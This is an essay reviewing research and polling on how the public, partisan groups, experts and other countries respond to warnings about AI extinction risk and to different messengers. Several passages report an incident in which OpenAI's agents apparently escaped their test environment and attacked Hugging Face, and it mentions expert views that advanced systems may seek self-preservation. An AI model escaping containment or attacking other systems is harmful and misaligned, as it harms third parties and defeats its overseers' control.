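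A car seller's friend is more believable when he says the brakes are about to fail than when he praises the car. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and colleagues tested what happens when people argue against their own interest. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly reports their best-known result, that a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Listeners would expect a criminal to want weaker courts, so when he argues for the opposite, they can't attribute it to self-interest and are more inclined to think he means it.

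This doesn't settle how listeners should take a warning from Amodei, because people who hear the same words and accept the same facts about his company can disagree about where his interest lies. Those who think alarm drives customers away will see him as speaking against his interest, like the criminal asking for tougher courts, while those who agree with David Sacks that Anthropic wants rules to keep out competitors will see him as serving it, like a prosecutor asking for more power.

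In *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, Wood (1978) reviewed the early studies and noted that the predicted effect did not always appear. In one of these studies, from 1968, a speaker who said what people expected him to say lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. So a poll showing that people distrust a messenger isn't enough to show that his warnings fail to persuade them.

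Wood also describes an experiment, carried out with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, on how audiences allow for bias. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. A thorough clean-up would put the company's finances at risk, while a gradual one might ruin the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the thorough clean-up. The researchers told some participants that the lawyer had worked for industrial interests and others that the lawyer had worked for environmental ones. They also varied whether participants were told that the crowd was made up of company workers or of environmentalists and people in the tourist trade.

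Participants who knew that the candidate came from the environmental side suspected a knowledge bias, meaning that he believed what he said but had a slanted view of the facts. When he made the speech to environmentalists, participants suspected a reporting bias, meaning that he was telling the crowd what it wanted to hear. They judged him sincere in the first case and insincere in the second, but he wasn't very persuasive in either. He was more persuasive when his speech went against what people would expect from his background or his audience.

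These two kinds of bias help explain why the argument over sincerity has settled so little. Scott Alexander's evidence that Amodei already feared AI in 2013 is a good answer to a charge of reporting bias like Sacks's, but not to Andrew Sharp's charge of knowledge bias. Sharp accepts that the industry's leaders are sincere and calls them zealots. The evidence may even help Sharp's case, since a man who has feared something for thirteen years might see every new result as confirmation. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sell no AI, but they have worked on the same danger for so long that a listener could easily suspect them of knowledge bias too. Geoffrey Hinton is harder to dismiss this way because he spent most of his career developing neural networks and changed his mind late.

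Wood's thesis was designed to test how far the benefit of speaking against expectation extends. Wood predicted that the benefit would disappear when the speaker's position was very far from the listeners', because listeners would sooner believe that the speaker was biased than that they themselves were so wrong. If this prediction is right and also applies to AI risk, a surprising messenger will help most with people who already find the danger somewhat plausible, and very little with those who find extinction absurd.

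People also depend less on the messenger when the subject matters more to them. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two. The speaker's likability affected only those who expected to discuss something else.

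The result is about likability, which differs from credibility, but it suggests that a messenger matters most to people who come across a warning in passing. That implies lawmakers in a 45-minute briefing would rely more on the arguments, but García Martínez found that showing them the names under the 2023 statement worked well. Few lawmakers can check a claim about machine learning themselves, so it is sensible for them to ask which experts believe it instead.

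### What a resignation should be worth

An example shows how much the messenger would matter to a listener who reasoned perfectly. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is a mortal danger to humanity. She can picture this as 1,000 possible worlds, and the danger is real in 100 of them.

The head of an AI company now warns the public. She thinks he would do this in 60% of the dangerous worlds and in 40% of the safe ones, where he would either be mistaken or benefit from the warning. She would therefore hear the warning in 60 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 360 of the 900 safe ones, so the chance that she is in a dangerous world is 60 out of 420, or about 14%.

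Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, that makes 100 dangerous and 900 safe. A researcher then resigns to give a warning and loses a fortune by doing so. The listener thinks this would happen in 20% of the dangerous worlds but only 2% of the safe ones, which gives 20 dangerous worlds and 18 safe ones. Her estimate of the danger rises from 10% to 20 out of 38, or about 53%.

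Only the ratio between the two percentages matters. The company head's warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and the resignation is ten times as likely. Multiplying the listener's starting odds of 1 to 9 by these ratios gives 1.5 to 9 after the warning and 10 to 9 after the resignation. A costly signal is so informative because the researcher, who is less likely than the company head to speak up whether or not the danger is real, is especially unlikely to do so if it isn't.

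Real listeners differ from this one, sometimes with good reason. One difference is that they disagree about the ratio. Sacks suggested that somebody had orchestrated Jacob Coxon's resignation. A listener who believes that will think the resignation about as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, and will keep their estimate at 10%.

Giving up a fortune also shows only that the researcher believes the warning. If researchers are twice as likely to believe in the danger when it is real as when it isn't, perfect proof of sincerity would double the odds the woman gives to the danger being real, raising her estimate from 10% to 18%. To get to 53%, she has to think that researchers are rarely wrong about the danger, as well as honest.

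She should also allow for how the news reached her. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each with a 1% chance of resigning in alarm if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Any particular researcher's resignation is still ten times as likely if the danger is real, but she hears about whoever happens to resign. The chance that at least one of the thousand resigns is almost 100% if the danger is real and 63% if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.6. That raises her estimate only to 15%, hardly further than the company head did. She would learn much more by counting the resignations, because she should expect about ten if the danger is real and one if it isn't.

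Finally, most people don't work out odds, and the Yale students show that people can keep believing a conclusion after forgetting its source. The changes researchers have measured are also much smaller than a jump from 10% to 53%. Reading one argument raised estimates by 1.3 percentage points in AI Impacts' poll, and the articles and videos Existential Risk Observatory tested raised them by about seven. Neither study included a resignation, so a warning backed by personal sacrifice might well raise estimates more.

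### Whom people say they trust

When pollsters ask Americans whom they trust on AI, university researchers usually come first. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. For guidance on AI safety, respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists.

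The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies, and that far fewer named AI companies and their leaders. The 69% combines several answers, so the share for university researchers on their own must be lower. A finding that the public trusts researchers at non-profits also suits the institute, which is a non-profit.

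University researchers were already ahead some years earlier, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). In a survey led by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 50% of Americans trusted university researchers to build AI, and 49% trusted the American military. The question was about building AI, and people can be good at building something without being good at judging its dangers. The military's near tie for first also suggests that many respondents were expressing general respect for certain institutions.

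One in five adults in the 2025 survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was higher among people who had never used AI (35%), people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30%) and conservatives (29%). The figure for very concerned people suggests that a better messenger may not solve the problem. They are already worried, but those who trust nobody may not listen to a messenger who proposes a remedy.

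Bryson Gillette also scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. Of the 24% who scored high, about a quarter trusted nobody. The 15% who scored low trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. A warning from a chief executive may therefore carry the most weight with the people who know least about AI, although only about 300 people scored low.

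Trusted messengers also have to reach their audience. Respondents got most of their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, so they will usually hear a university researcher's warning secondhand.

Americans trust AI scientists less than scientists in general. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, though fewer do than before the pandemic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a study in which a national sample rated different kinds of scientists on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, and views of AI scientists did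 not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025.

People distrusted AI scientists mainly for a lack of prudence, because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. This is a strange kind of distrust for someone like Hinton to face, since he is saying something similar. A person who thinks AI scientists are careless already accepts part of the warning, and might agree with it while thinking poorly of the scientist. This distrust would presumably weaken reassurances from AI scientists more than their warnings.

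Company leaders are the least trusted messengers. The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew survey from April 2025 in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked just over 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 81% did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir, 70% did not trust Elon Musk and 69% did not trust Sam Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

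More than two thirds also distrusted Amodei, according to Common Dreams (2026). TechSpot ranks Altman second in trust, behind Nadella, so Amodei did no better than Altman despite having warned about the technology for years. Among young adults, at least, his warnings had not made him stand out as the responsible one. This may be because he is less famous. Respondents apparently could not say that they had never heard of someone, since TechSpot's lowest distrust figure for any of the nine, 65%, and Nadella's 35% trust add up to 100%.

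Warnings by chief executives could still be useful despite this poll. CNBC and Generation Lab asked whether people trusted the executives to act responsibly, which is different from believing them when they say AI is dangerous. A 25-year-old who thinks Altman is reckless has one more reason to worry about what he is building. Few of these men are as distrusted as Pravda was at Yale, and Altman's 31% is closer to the figure for the gossip columnist, who persuaded students about the future of cinemas at least as well as Fortune did.

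### Hiding the speaker's name

Another way to study the messenger's effect is to hide who the messenger is. In January 2026, Toscano and Stone showed almost 6,200 people five real statements about AI, in random order, without saying who had made them (*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, 2026). Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI.

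Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI builders must cultivate "moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" and for a rich elite. Altman's statement on the benefits of faster scientific progress had less support, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. For Sacks's call to clear away red tape so that American companies can win, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI perhaps the best thing civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation; 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

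The ranking shows which words people liked. The Pope's had an advantage because it is hard to object to systems that reflect justice and a reverence for life, whereas Hawley's and Andreessen's statements are contentious. None of the five statements was an extinction warning. Toscano and Stone would have had to show the speakers' names to half the sample to find out what effect the names had.

With Altman's name hidden, people who agreed with his statement outnumbered those who disagreed by about two to one, though 69% of young adults in the CNBC poll said they don't trust him. This shows that many people can agree with what a distrusted speaker says about AI. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison can't show how much his name would have reduced agreement.

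### A scientist or a journalist

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the messenger at random. They recruited 2,142 Americans for a preregistered survey experiment on whether AI is good or bad for the environment. Participants read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist, about either the energy AI can save or the energy it uses. A control group read nothing.

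Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved people from that average.

| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content made a large difference and the messenger almost none. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the messenger affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With that many outcomes, this result could easily be chance. Criticism from either source also affected broader views. People who read that AI uses a lot of energy became 5.4 points more supportive of regulating AI companies and 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity.

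This result can be reconciled with Hovland and Weiss's because their experiment tested a much larger gap in trust. Brodeur and colleagues' journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had science behind them, and neither messenger stood to gain. At Yale, the gap in trust between Oppenheimer and Pravda was 92 percentage points. Perhaps it matters little which of two fairly respectable messengers delivers a warning, but a messenger whom listeners actively distrust makes it less persuasive. That would be good news for university researchers, whose warnings mostly reach the public through journalists.

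A 2019 experiment cited by Brodeur and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation. It studied how households choose their heating and compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The messenger again made no difference, although the wording made a substantial one. But heating is less contentious than AI, and people probably have no strong feelings about the motives of those who advise on it.

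### Company leaders and a real incident

In late July 2026, the research firm Engagious played a script about AI to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. The script cited warnings from the company leaders Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

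By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had come out. Engagious replaced the three men with a plain account of the attack. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The danger, which had sounded like conjecture in July, now seemed to them to have already begun.

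This is weak evidence that facts persuade better than messengers, because Engagious had no control group, gives no sample size, and used different participants in August. The script had also changed in other ways. It now admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Engagious had also replaced a line about AI making people dumber, which had been ineffective because users didn't think it applied to them, with one about AI being dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could removing the three names, whatever replaced them.

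The incident still seems likely to have accounted for much of the message's effect because, unlike a chief executive's opinion, it lets listeners judge for themselves whether software that escapes its test environment and hacks another company is alarming. They do have to believe that it happened, but the participants evidently believed a script that wasn't attributed to anyone famous. A listener who suspects Altman of exaggerating the danger would also have to wonder why his company would want people to know that its own agents had attacked somebody.

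In results from July, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives could therefore be unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei and still want most of what a safety campaign would ask for, which limits how much the choice of messenger matters.

### The same warning under different names

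Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment in which people read the same extinction warning from different messengers. In Existential Risk Observatory's tests, one group watched Musk and another watched a CNN item about Stephen Hawking, but the words and pictures also differed. Everyone in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard the same speaker, Soares. Strong claims about messengers, such as that chief executives discredit the cause or that scientists would rescue it, are therefore extrapolations from other topics and from polls about trust.

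The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Hovland and Weiss deceived their students so that they could put either source's name under either conclusion. Researchers studying AI wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed the same sentence in 2023. One group could read it with Hinton's name, another with Altman's and a third with Amodei's. A fourth would read it with no name, to provide the baseline that the Yale experiment lacked, and a fifth would read nothing.

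Participants would then estimate the danger and say why they thought the person had signed. Their reasons would show whether they suspected a reporting bias or a knowledge bias. If most suspected that the signer wanted to sell something, a financial sacrifice such as postponing a share offering could help. If they thought the signer was sincere but obsessed, the sacrifice would not help, and a messenger who used to disagree would be a better choice.

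A second survey a month later, with the names left out, would show whether the sleeper effect applies to a subject that is constantly in the news. If it does, a warning from Altman might eventually persuade as many people as the same warning from Hinton. If the warning with Altman's name still persuaded fewer people than the one with no name, campaigners would have good reason to stop quoting chief executives, as Engagious did between July and August.

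## Whether politics, income and expertise divide audiences

American liberals are more likely than conservatives to worry that AI could end humanity. The warnings may put conservatives off, or conservatives may respond to an argument much as liberals do but have started from different views or heard different things since. A campaign should try to reach more conservatives unless its warnings put them off, in which case reaching them does harm.

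### The view that identity decides

People engage in motivated reasoning when they steer their thinking toward a conclusion they already want. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and each side reportedly became more convinced of its original view. Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds that people reason this way to protect their group's values, whether individualist or communitarian, against scientific findings that threaten them.

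For AI, the theory would predict that an individualist who hears that only government control can prevent a catastrophe may decide that the danger is not real. A more forceful warning would then increase the backlash, because it would pose a greater threat to the listener's values. Experiments can test this prediction.

### Small shifts in the same direction

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that the prediction is wrong. Across 23 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, immigration and free trade, people from opposing groups moved toward the view the message argued for, usually by about five percentage points. After ten days, between a third and a half of the effect remained.

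In one of these experiments, some participants read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president. He wanted to replace the American tax code with a flat 14.5% rate. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). The table shows how far the article moved each party's average.

| Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
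|---|---|---|
| 860 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks | +1.13 | +0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 |

Democrats on Mechanical Turk moved toward a Republican's tax plan, which is hard to reconcile with the identity view. But "parallel" overstates how similar the two parties' responses were. Republicans there moved about twice as far, a difference too large to be chance, so the article left the parties further apart. Among the policy professionals, the Democrats' shift was small enough to be chance. Coppock concedes that effects are not identical across groups. He mainly argues that they rarely run in opposite directions, and he found no backlash in any of the experiments.

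Coppock also argues that so many people believe in backlash because they see others dislike messages that contradict them and mistake that dislike for a failure to persuade. A conservative who scoffs at a warning from Dario Amodei may still come away thinking the danger is slightly more likely.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 contentious issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. They had looked where earlier research gave reason to expect backlash. A 2010 study, for example, had reported that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had none. Politics still made some difference to how readily people accepted a correction. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that people were "extra happy" to accept one that contradicted the other side.

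A correction about Iraq's weapons concerns a fact that inspectors can check, but an extinction warning is a forecast, which people may find easier to dismiss. So although these experiments make backlash against AI warnings unlikely, they don't rule it out.

### What AI experiments show by group

The best evidence from AI research comes from Battiston and colleagues, who tested a politician's statements about automation and jobs in an experiment in three countries. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology, country or knowledge of AI. If the sample is split evenly into left and right, the experiment could have missed a difference of four or five points between the two sides. But it is very unlikely to have missed one side moving several points in the opposite direction to the average effect of 6.7 points, because the gap between the sides would then have been much larger.

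The statements' effects also depended on what people had believed beforehand. The gloomy statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, and the cheerful one reduced demand for government intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. Motivated reasoning predicts roughly the reverse, that people will accept the message they already agree with. This may be partly because confirmed pessimists had little room to become gloomier. However, among people over 65, people outside work and education, and people who disliked technology, the statements pushed choices of petition toward the extremes.

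None of this research tested an extinction warning. The closest evidence on American liberals and conservatives comes from Engagious' focus groups, in which both groups took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about the attack on Hugging Face.

Since 2023, worry about extinction has grown a lot among liberals but not among conservatives, which is puzzling if both groups respond to arguments in much the same way. Coppock's general explanation is that groups come to differ because they hear different arguments and follow different cues. Coppock treats party cues, which signal where a party or its leaders stand, as the main exception to parallel persuasion. For example, news that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. So liberals and conservatives may respond in the same direction to arguments about AI but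 in opposite directions to politicians' statements about it.

### Democrats and Republicans in 2026

The gap between the parties on AI depends a lot on the question. The table compares answers from the AI Policy Institute's June poll with those from two surveys earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

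| View | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards are better than no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 77% |
| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it | AI Policy Institute | 84% | 83% |
| America should restrict AI exports to adversaries | AI Policy Institute | 61% | 72% |
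| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% |
| Worried about losing work to AI (employed people) | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 50% | 32% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 65% | 53% |

The partisan gaps on the off switch and mandatory standards could be due to chance, since the poll had only about 340 Republicans. Both proposals are also easy to agree with. Few people of any party will tell a pollster that powerful machines should have no off switch, so that question can't reveal much disagreement even if it exists.

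Annenberg's question produced a gap of 24 points, perhaps because it asks people to judge the record of Donald Trump's government. The 53% of Republicans who said the government has done too little were criticising their own side, which makes theirs the more surprising result. The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap, though very large, was the smallest for any issue in the survey.

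Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. That year, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it, according to Pew Research Center. By February 2026 the Republican figure had fallen to 61% and the Democratic figure had risen to 74%, probably because people trust the government more when their own party runs it. This is awkward for campaigners, because their most willing supporters now want regulation from a government they don't trust to carry it out.

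Republicans and Democrats have also divided over AI companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats distrusted the companies, but two years later distrust was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reported the same pattern in the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations. In that survey, the parties rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats' views have since worsened and Republicans' have improved, under an administration that promotes the industry.

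### How AI could become a party issue

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examine why American state legislators from both parties cooperated on AI at first. They identify four things that can start a partisan fight.

Whether AI divides legislators by party depends partly on how people define the problem. Legislators can treat AI as something new, with no party position attached, or as a new form of an old dispute such as racial bias in policing. The proposed remedy also matters, because a tax on robots to fund a universal basic income will divide legislators who could all accept a limited safety standard. Conservatives in Engagious' research similarly accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". Another factor is who takes part in the debate. Academics can be credible to both parties, whereas civil rights groups and technology executives tend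 to provoke an opposing coalition. Finally, AI can come up in a policy area where the parties already have fixed positions, such as criminal justice, or in a quieter one, such as disaster planning. A bill's backers look for the friendliest area, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

They argue that cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised, AI became tied to issues already associated with particular parties, and mild early measures gave way to tougher ones. Their evidence for the early period is limited. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and heard back from 129, and their four case studies, from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, cover only bills that passed. Including bills that died in partisan fights might have changed the findings.

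By these standards, extinction warnings had some protection from partisan division, since neither party was identified with the issue. The proposed remedies were always more likely to divide people, because a ban or an international treaty requires a powerful government. Many of the people asking for these measures are also technology executives, whom Jacobson and colleagues would expect to divide legislators.

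Trump gave a strong party cue in September when he called the danger a hoax. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* suggests that such a cue can change opinions, since survey respondents shifted their positions to match Trump's. Republicans resisted more on issues they cared about personally, but only when he took a liberal position. When he took a conservative position, caring about the issue made them follow him more closely.

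Few voters rank AI as a high priority, so few have that reason to resist Trump's influence on the issue. If Republicans come to see regulating AI as a liberal cause, making them care more about AI could strengthen his influence over them. They don't clearly see it that way yet, but climate change also began as an issue without a settled party line. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. The institute campaigns for that position, and voters who prefer such a candidate in a hypothetical choice may still vote for a real opponent whom Trump endorses. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, an essay published in March 2026, argued that candidates of either party could take up opposition to AI's harms.

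### Sex, age and the "people like me" theory

Differences by sex and age are larger than most of the party differences. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 41% among people aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those aged 65 and over.

Women are more worried about AI than men, and Rethink Priorities found in earlier polling that they were also more supportive of a pause and of regulation. These findings count against a common theory that people decide what to worry about by asking whether people like them worry about it. If that were so, women should be harder to reach, because the best-known people giving extinction warnings are men, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

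This isn't conclusive, because women might worry even more if they heard the warnings from other women. The best evidence on this comes from studies of other topics. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* combines eight experiments in which canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps or strangers talked over video. On the whole, people were no more persuaded by someone who shared their sex or another demographic trait. A campaign may have other reasons to recruit more women as speakers, but matching speakers to listeners by sex probably won't make it much more persuasive.

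Although young people are less concerned about AI, 77% of those under 35 in the same poll wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control of it, compared with 84% of all voters. Their support for specific rules was weaker, with 50% preferring required government review of new systems to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, extinction messages did less badly with people aged 18 to 24 than with most other groups. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, although many of them are retired and have grown-up children. Extinction messages therefore don't appeal most to the age group that is most worried about AI in general.

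### Income, trust and two receptive groups

Trippenbach and colleagues report from their five-country survey that optimists about AI tend to be male and better off, while women and people on lower incomes worry considerably more. They link this to a 2025 finding by the communications firm Edelman that wealthier people also trust institutions more. They suggest that people for whom the system works see AI as part of it and expect to benefit, while people with a sense of grievance expect AI to be another thing that the powerful do to them.

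Trust may explain why richer people are more optimistic about AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues pieced this explanation together from two separate surveys and have not shown that trust causes the optimism. Richer people may instead have jobs that AI makes easier, or own shares in AI companies. The cause matters to campaigners because people who distrust institutions in general may distrust a university professor's warning as much as a chief executive's reassurance.

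Respondents to the same survey placed themselves between pairs of opposed statements on fifteen subjects, and an algorithm sorted them into twenty finer segments with similar answers. Trippenbach and colleagues picked out five segments that were both worried about AI and ready to take civic action, and they recommend two in particular.

One group, called the Tech-Positive Urbanites, includes about 20 million people across the five countries. They are educated and politically active, mostly work in mid-level office jobs, use AI heavily and would trust it to manage their money. They also worry about AI much more than average, and are twice as likely as other respondents to say that it could soon do almost everything in their job. A campaign that treats heavy AI users as opponents would therefore miss some of its most likely supporters.

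The World Guardians, about 31 million people, are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their jobs but worry about future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war. They tend to mistrust AI developers, and 60% say there is too little regulation. They do not fit well with the theory that comfortable people trust the system and therefore like AI.

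Trippenbach and colleagues call these segments receptive, but the researchers chose them because their members were already worried and active. They did not test whether a message persuades World Guardians more than other people. The segments are a reasonable guide to whom a campaign could recruit quickly, but they provide little evidence about whom it could persuade.

### AI experts as an audience

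Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't fully explain why people dismiss the warnings, because experts are divided too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Severin Field surveyed 111 experts, two thirds of them academics, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters.

People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want human-level AI to be built sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and put more weight on safety research. An extinction warning makes sense to this second group but can seem misplaced to the first, even when it comes from someone with impressive credentials.

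The experts are less divided than the two labels suggest. Field drew the clusters from correlations between answers, some as low as 0.25, which means many experts hold some beliefs from each. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field argues that many experts are sceptical because they have never learned the arguments. For example, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

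That comparison depends on only about 25 people who knew the term, some of them safety researchers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's test of four short readings was too small to show which causes which, because only 87 people got that far, or around 20 per reading. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

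Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts sent a much larger survey to thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Field reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the same survey found that researchers give real probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Their worries included misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. So campaigners can truthfully say that many experts take catastrophe seriously, but it would be misleading to say those experts expect it.

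Experts may also be harder to persuade because their views already take the arguments into account. This would fit the small shifts among well-informed people in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of ordinary Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement. About 31% disagreed with it, and the researchers sorted each of their written explanations into one or more themes.

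| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough to do harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

Hardly anyone dismissed the warning as science fiction, the objection campaigners seem to dread most, or made a technical argument against it. Some people thought AI could do only what its programmers told it to, which became harder to believe after the attack on Hugging Face. Many objected only that the danger had not arrived yet, without explaining why a future danger needs no preparation. Similarly, 42% of the experts in Field's sample agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

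The reasons people give for disagreeing may not be their real ones, since someone who dislikes a statement can find an argument afterward. Rethink Priorities found one large difference between groups, though it was exploring the data rather than testing a prediction. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Many named climate change, which the statement left out. Including it might have won over some of these younger people and lost some conservatives, but Rethink Priorities had no experiment to show which effect would be larger.

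## Why reception differs between countries

Most of the experiments on extinction warnings used American participants, and Americans are unusually wary of AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the spring of 2025. About half of Americans said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only Italians were as worried (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025). South Koreans were among the least worried, at 16%, but they were the most likely to agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk when a British government body asked people in nine countries about it.

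### General feeling about AI

Pew Research Center reported that the median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 34% across the 25 countries, compared with 19% in India. Respondents could also say they were equally concerned and excited, so a low figure for concern doesn't mean that everyone else is enthusiastic.

A newer poll by the British research firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that Nigerians were the most likely, on balance, to expect AI to improve society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. But Americans' feelings about AI were still slightly more positive than negative in the same poll, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Americans' answers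 can therefore be positive or negative overall within a single poll, depending on whether it asks about their feelings or about AI's effect on society.

The best-known contrast is between America and China. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The index draws on surveys of more than 30 countries, including Pew's and one by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia.

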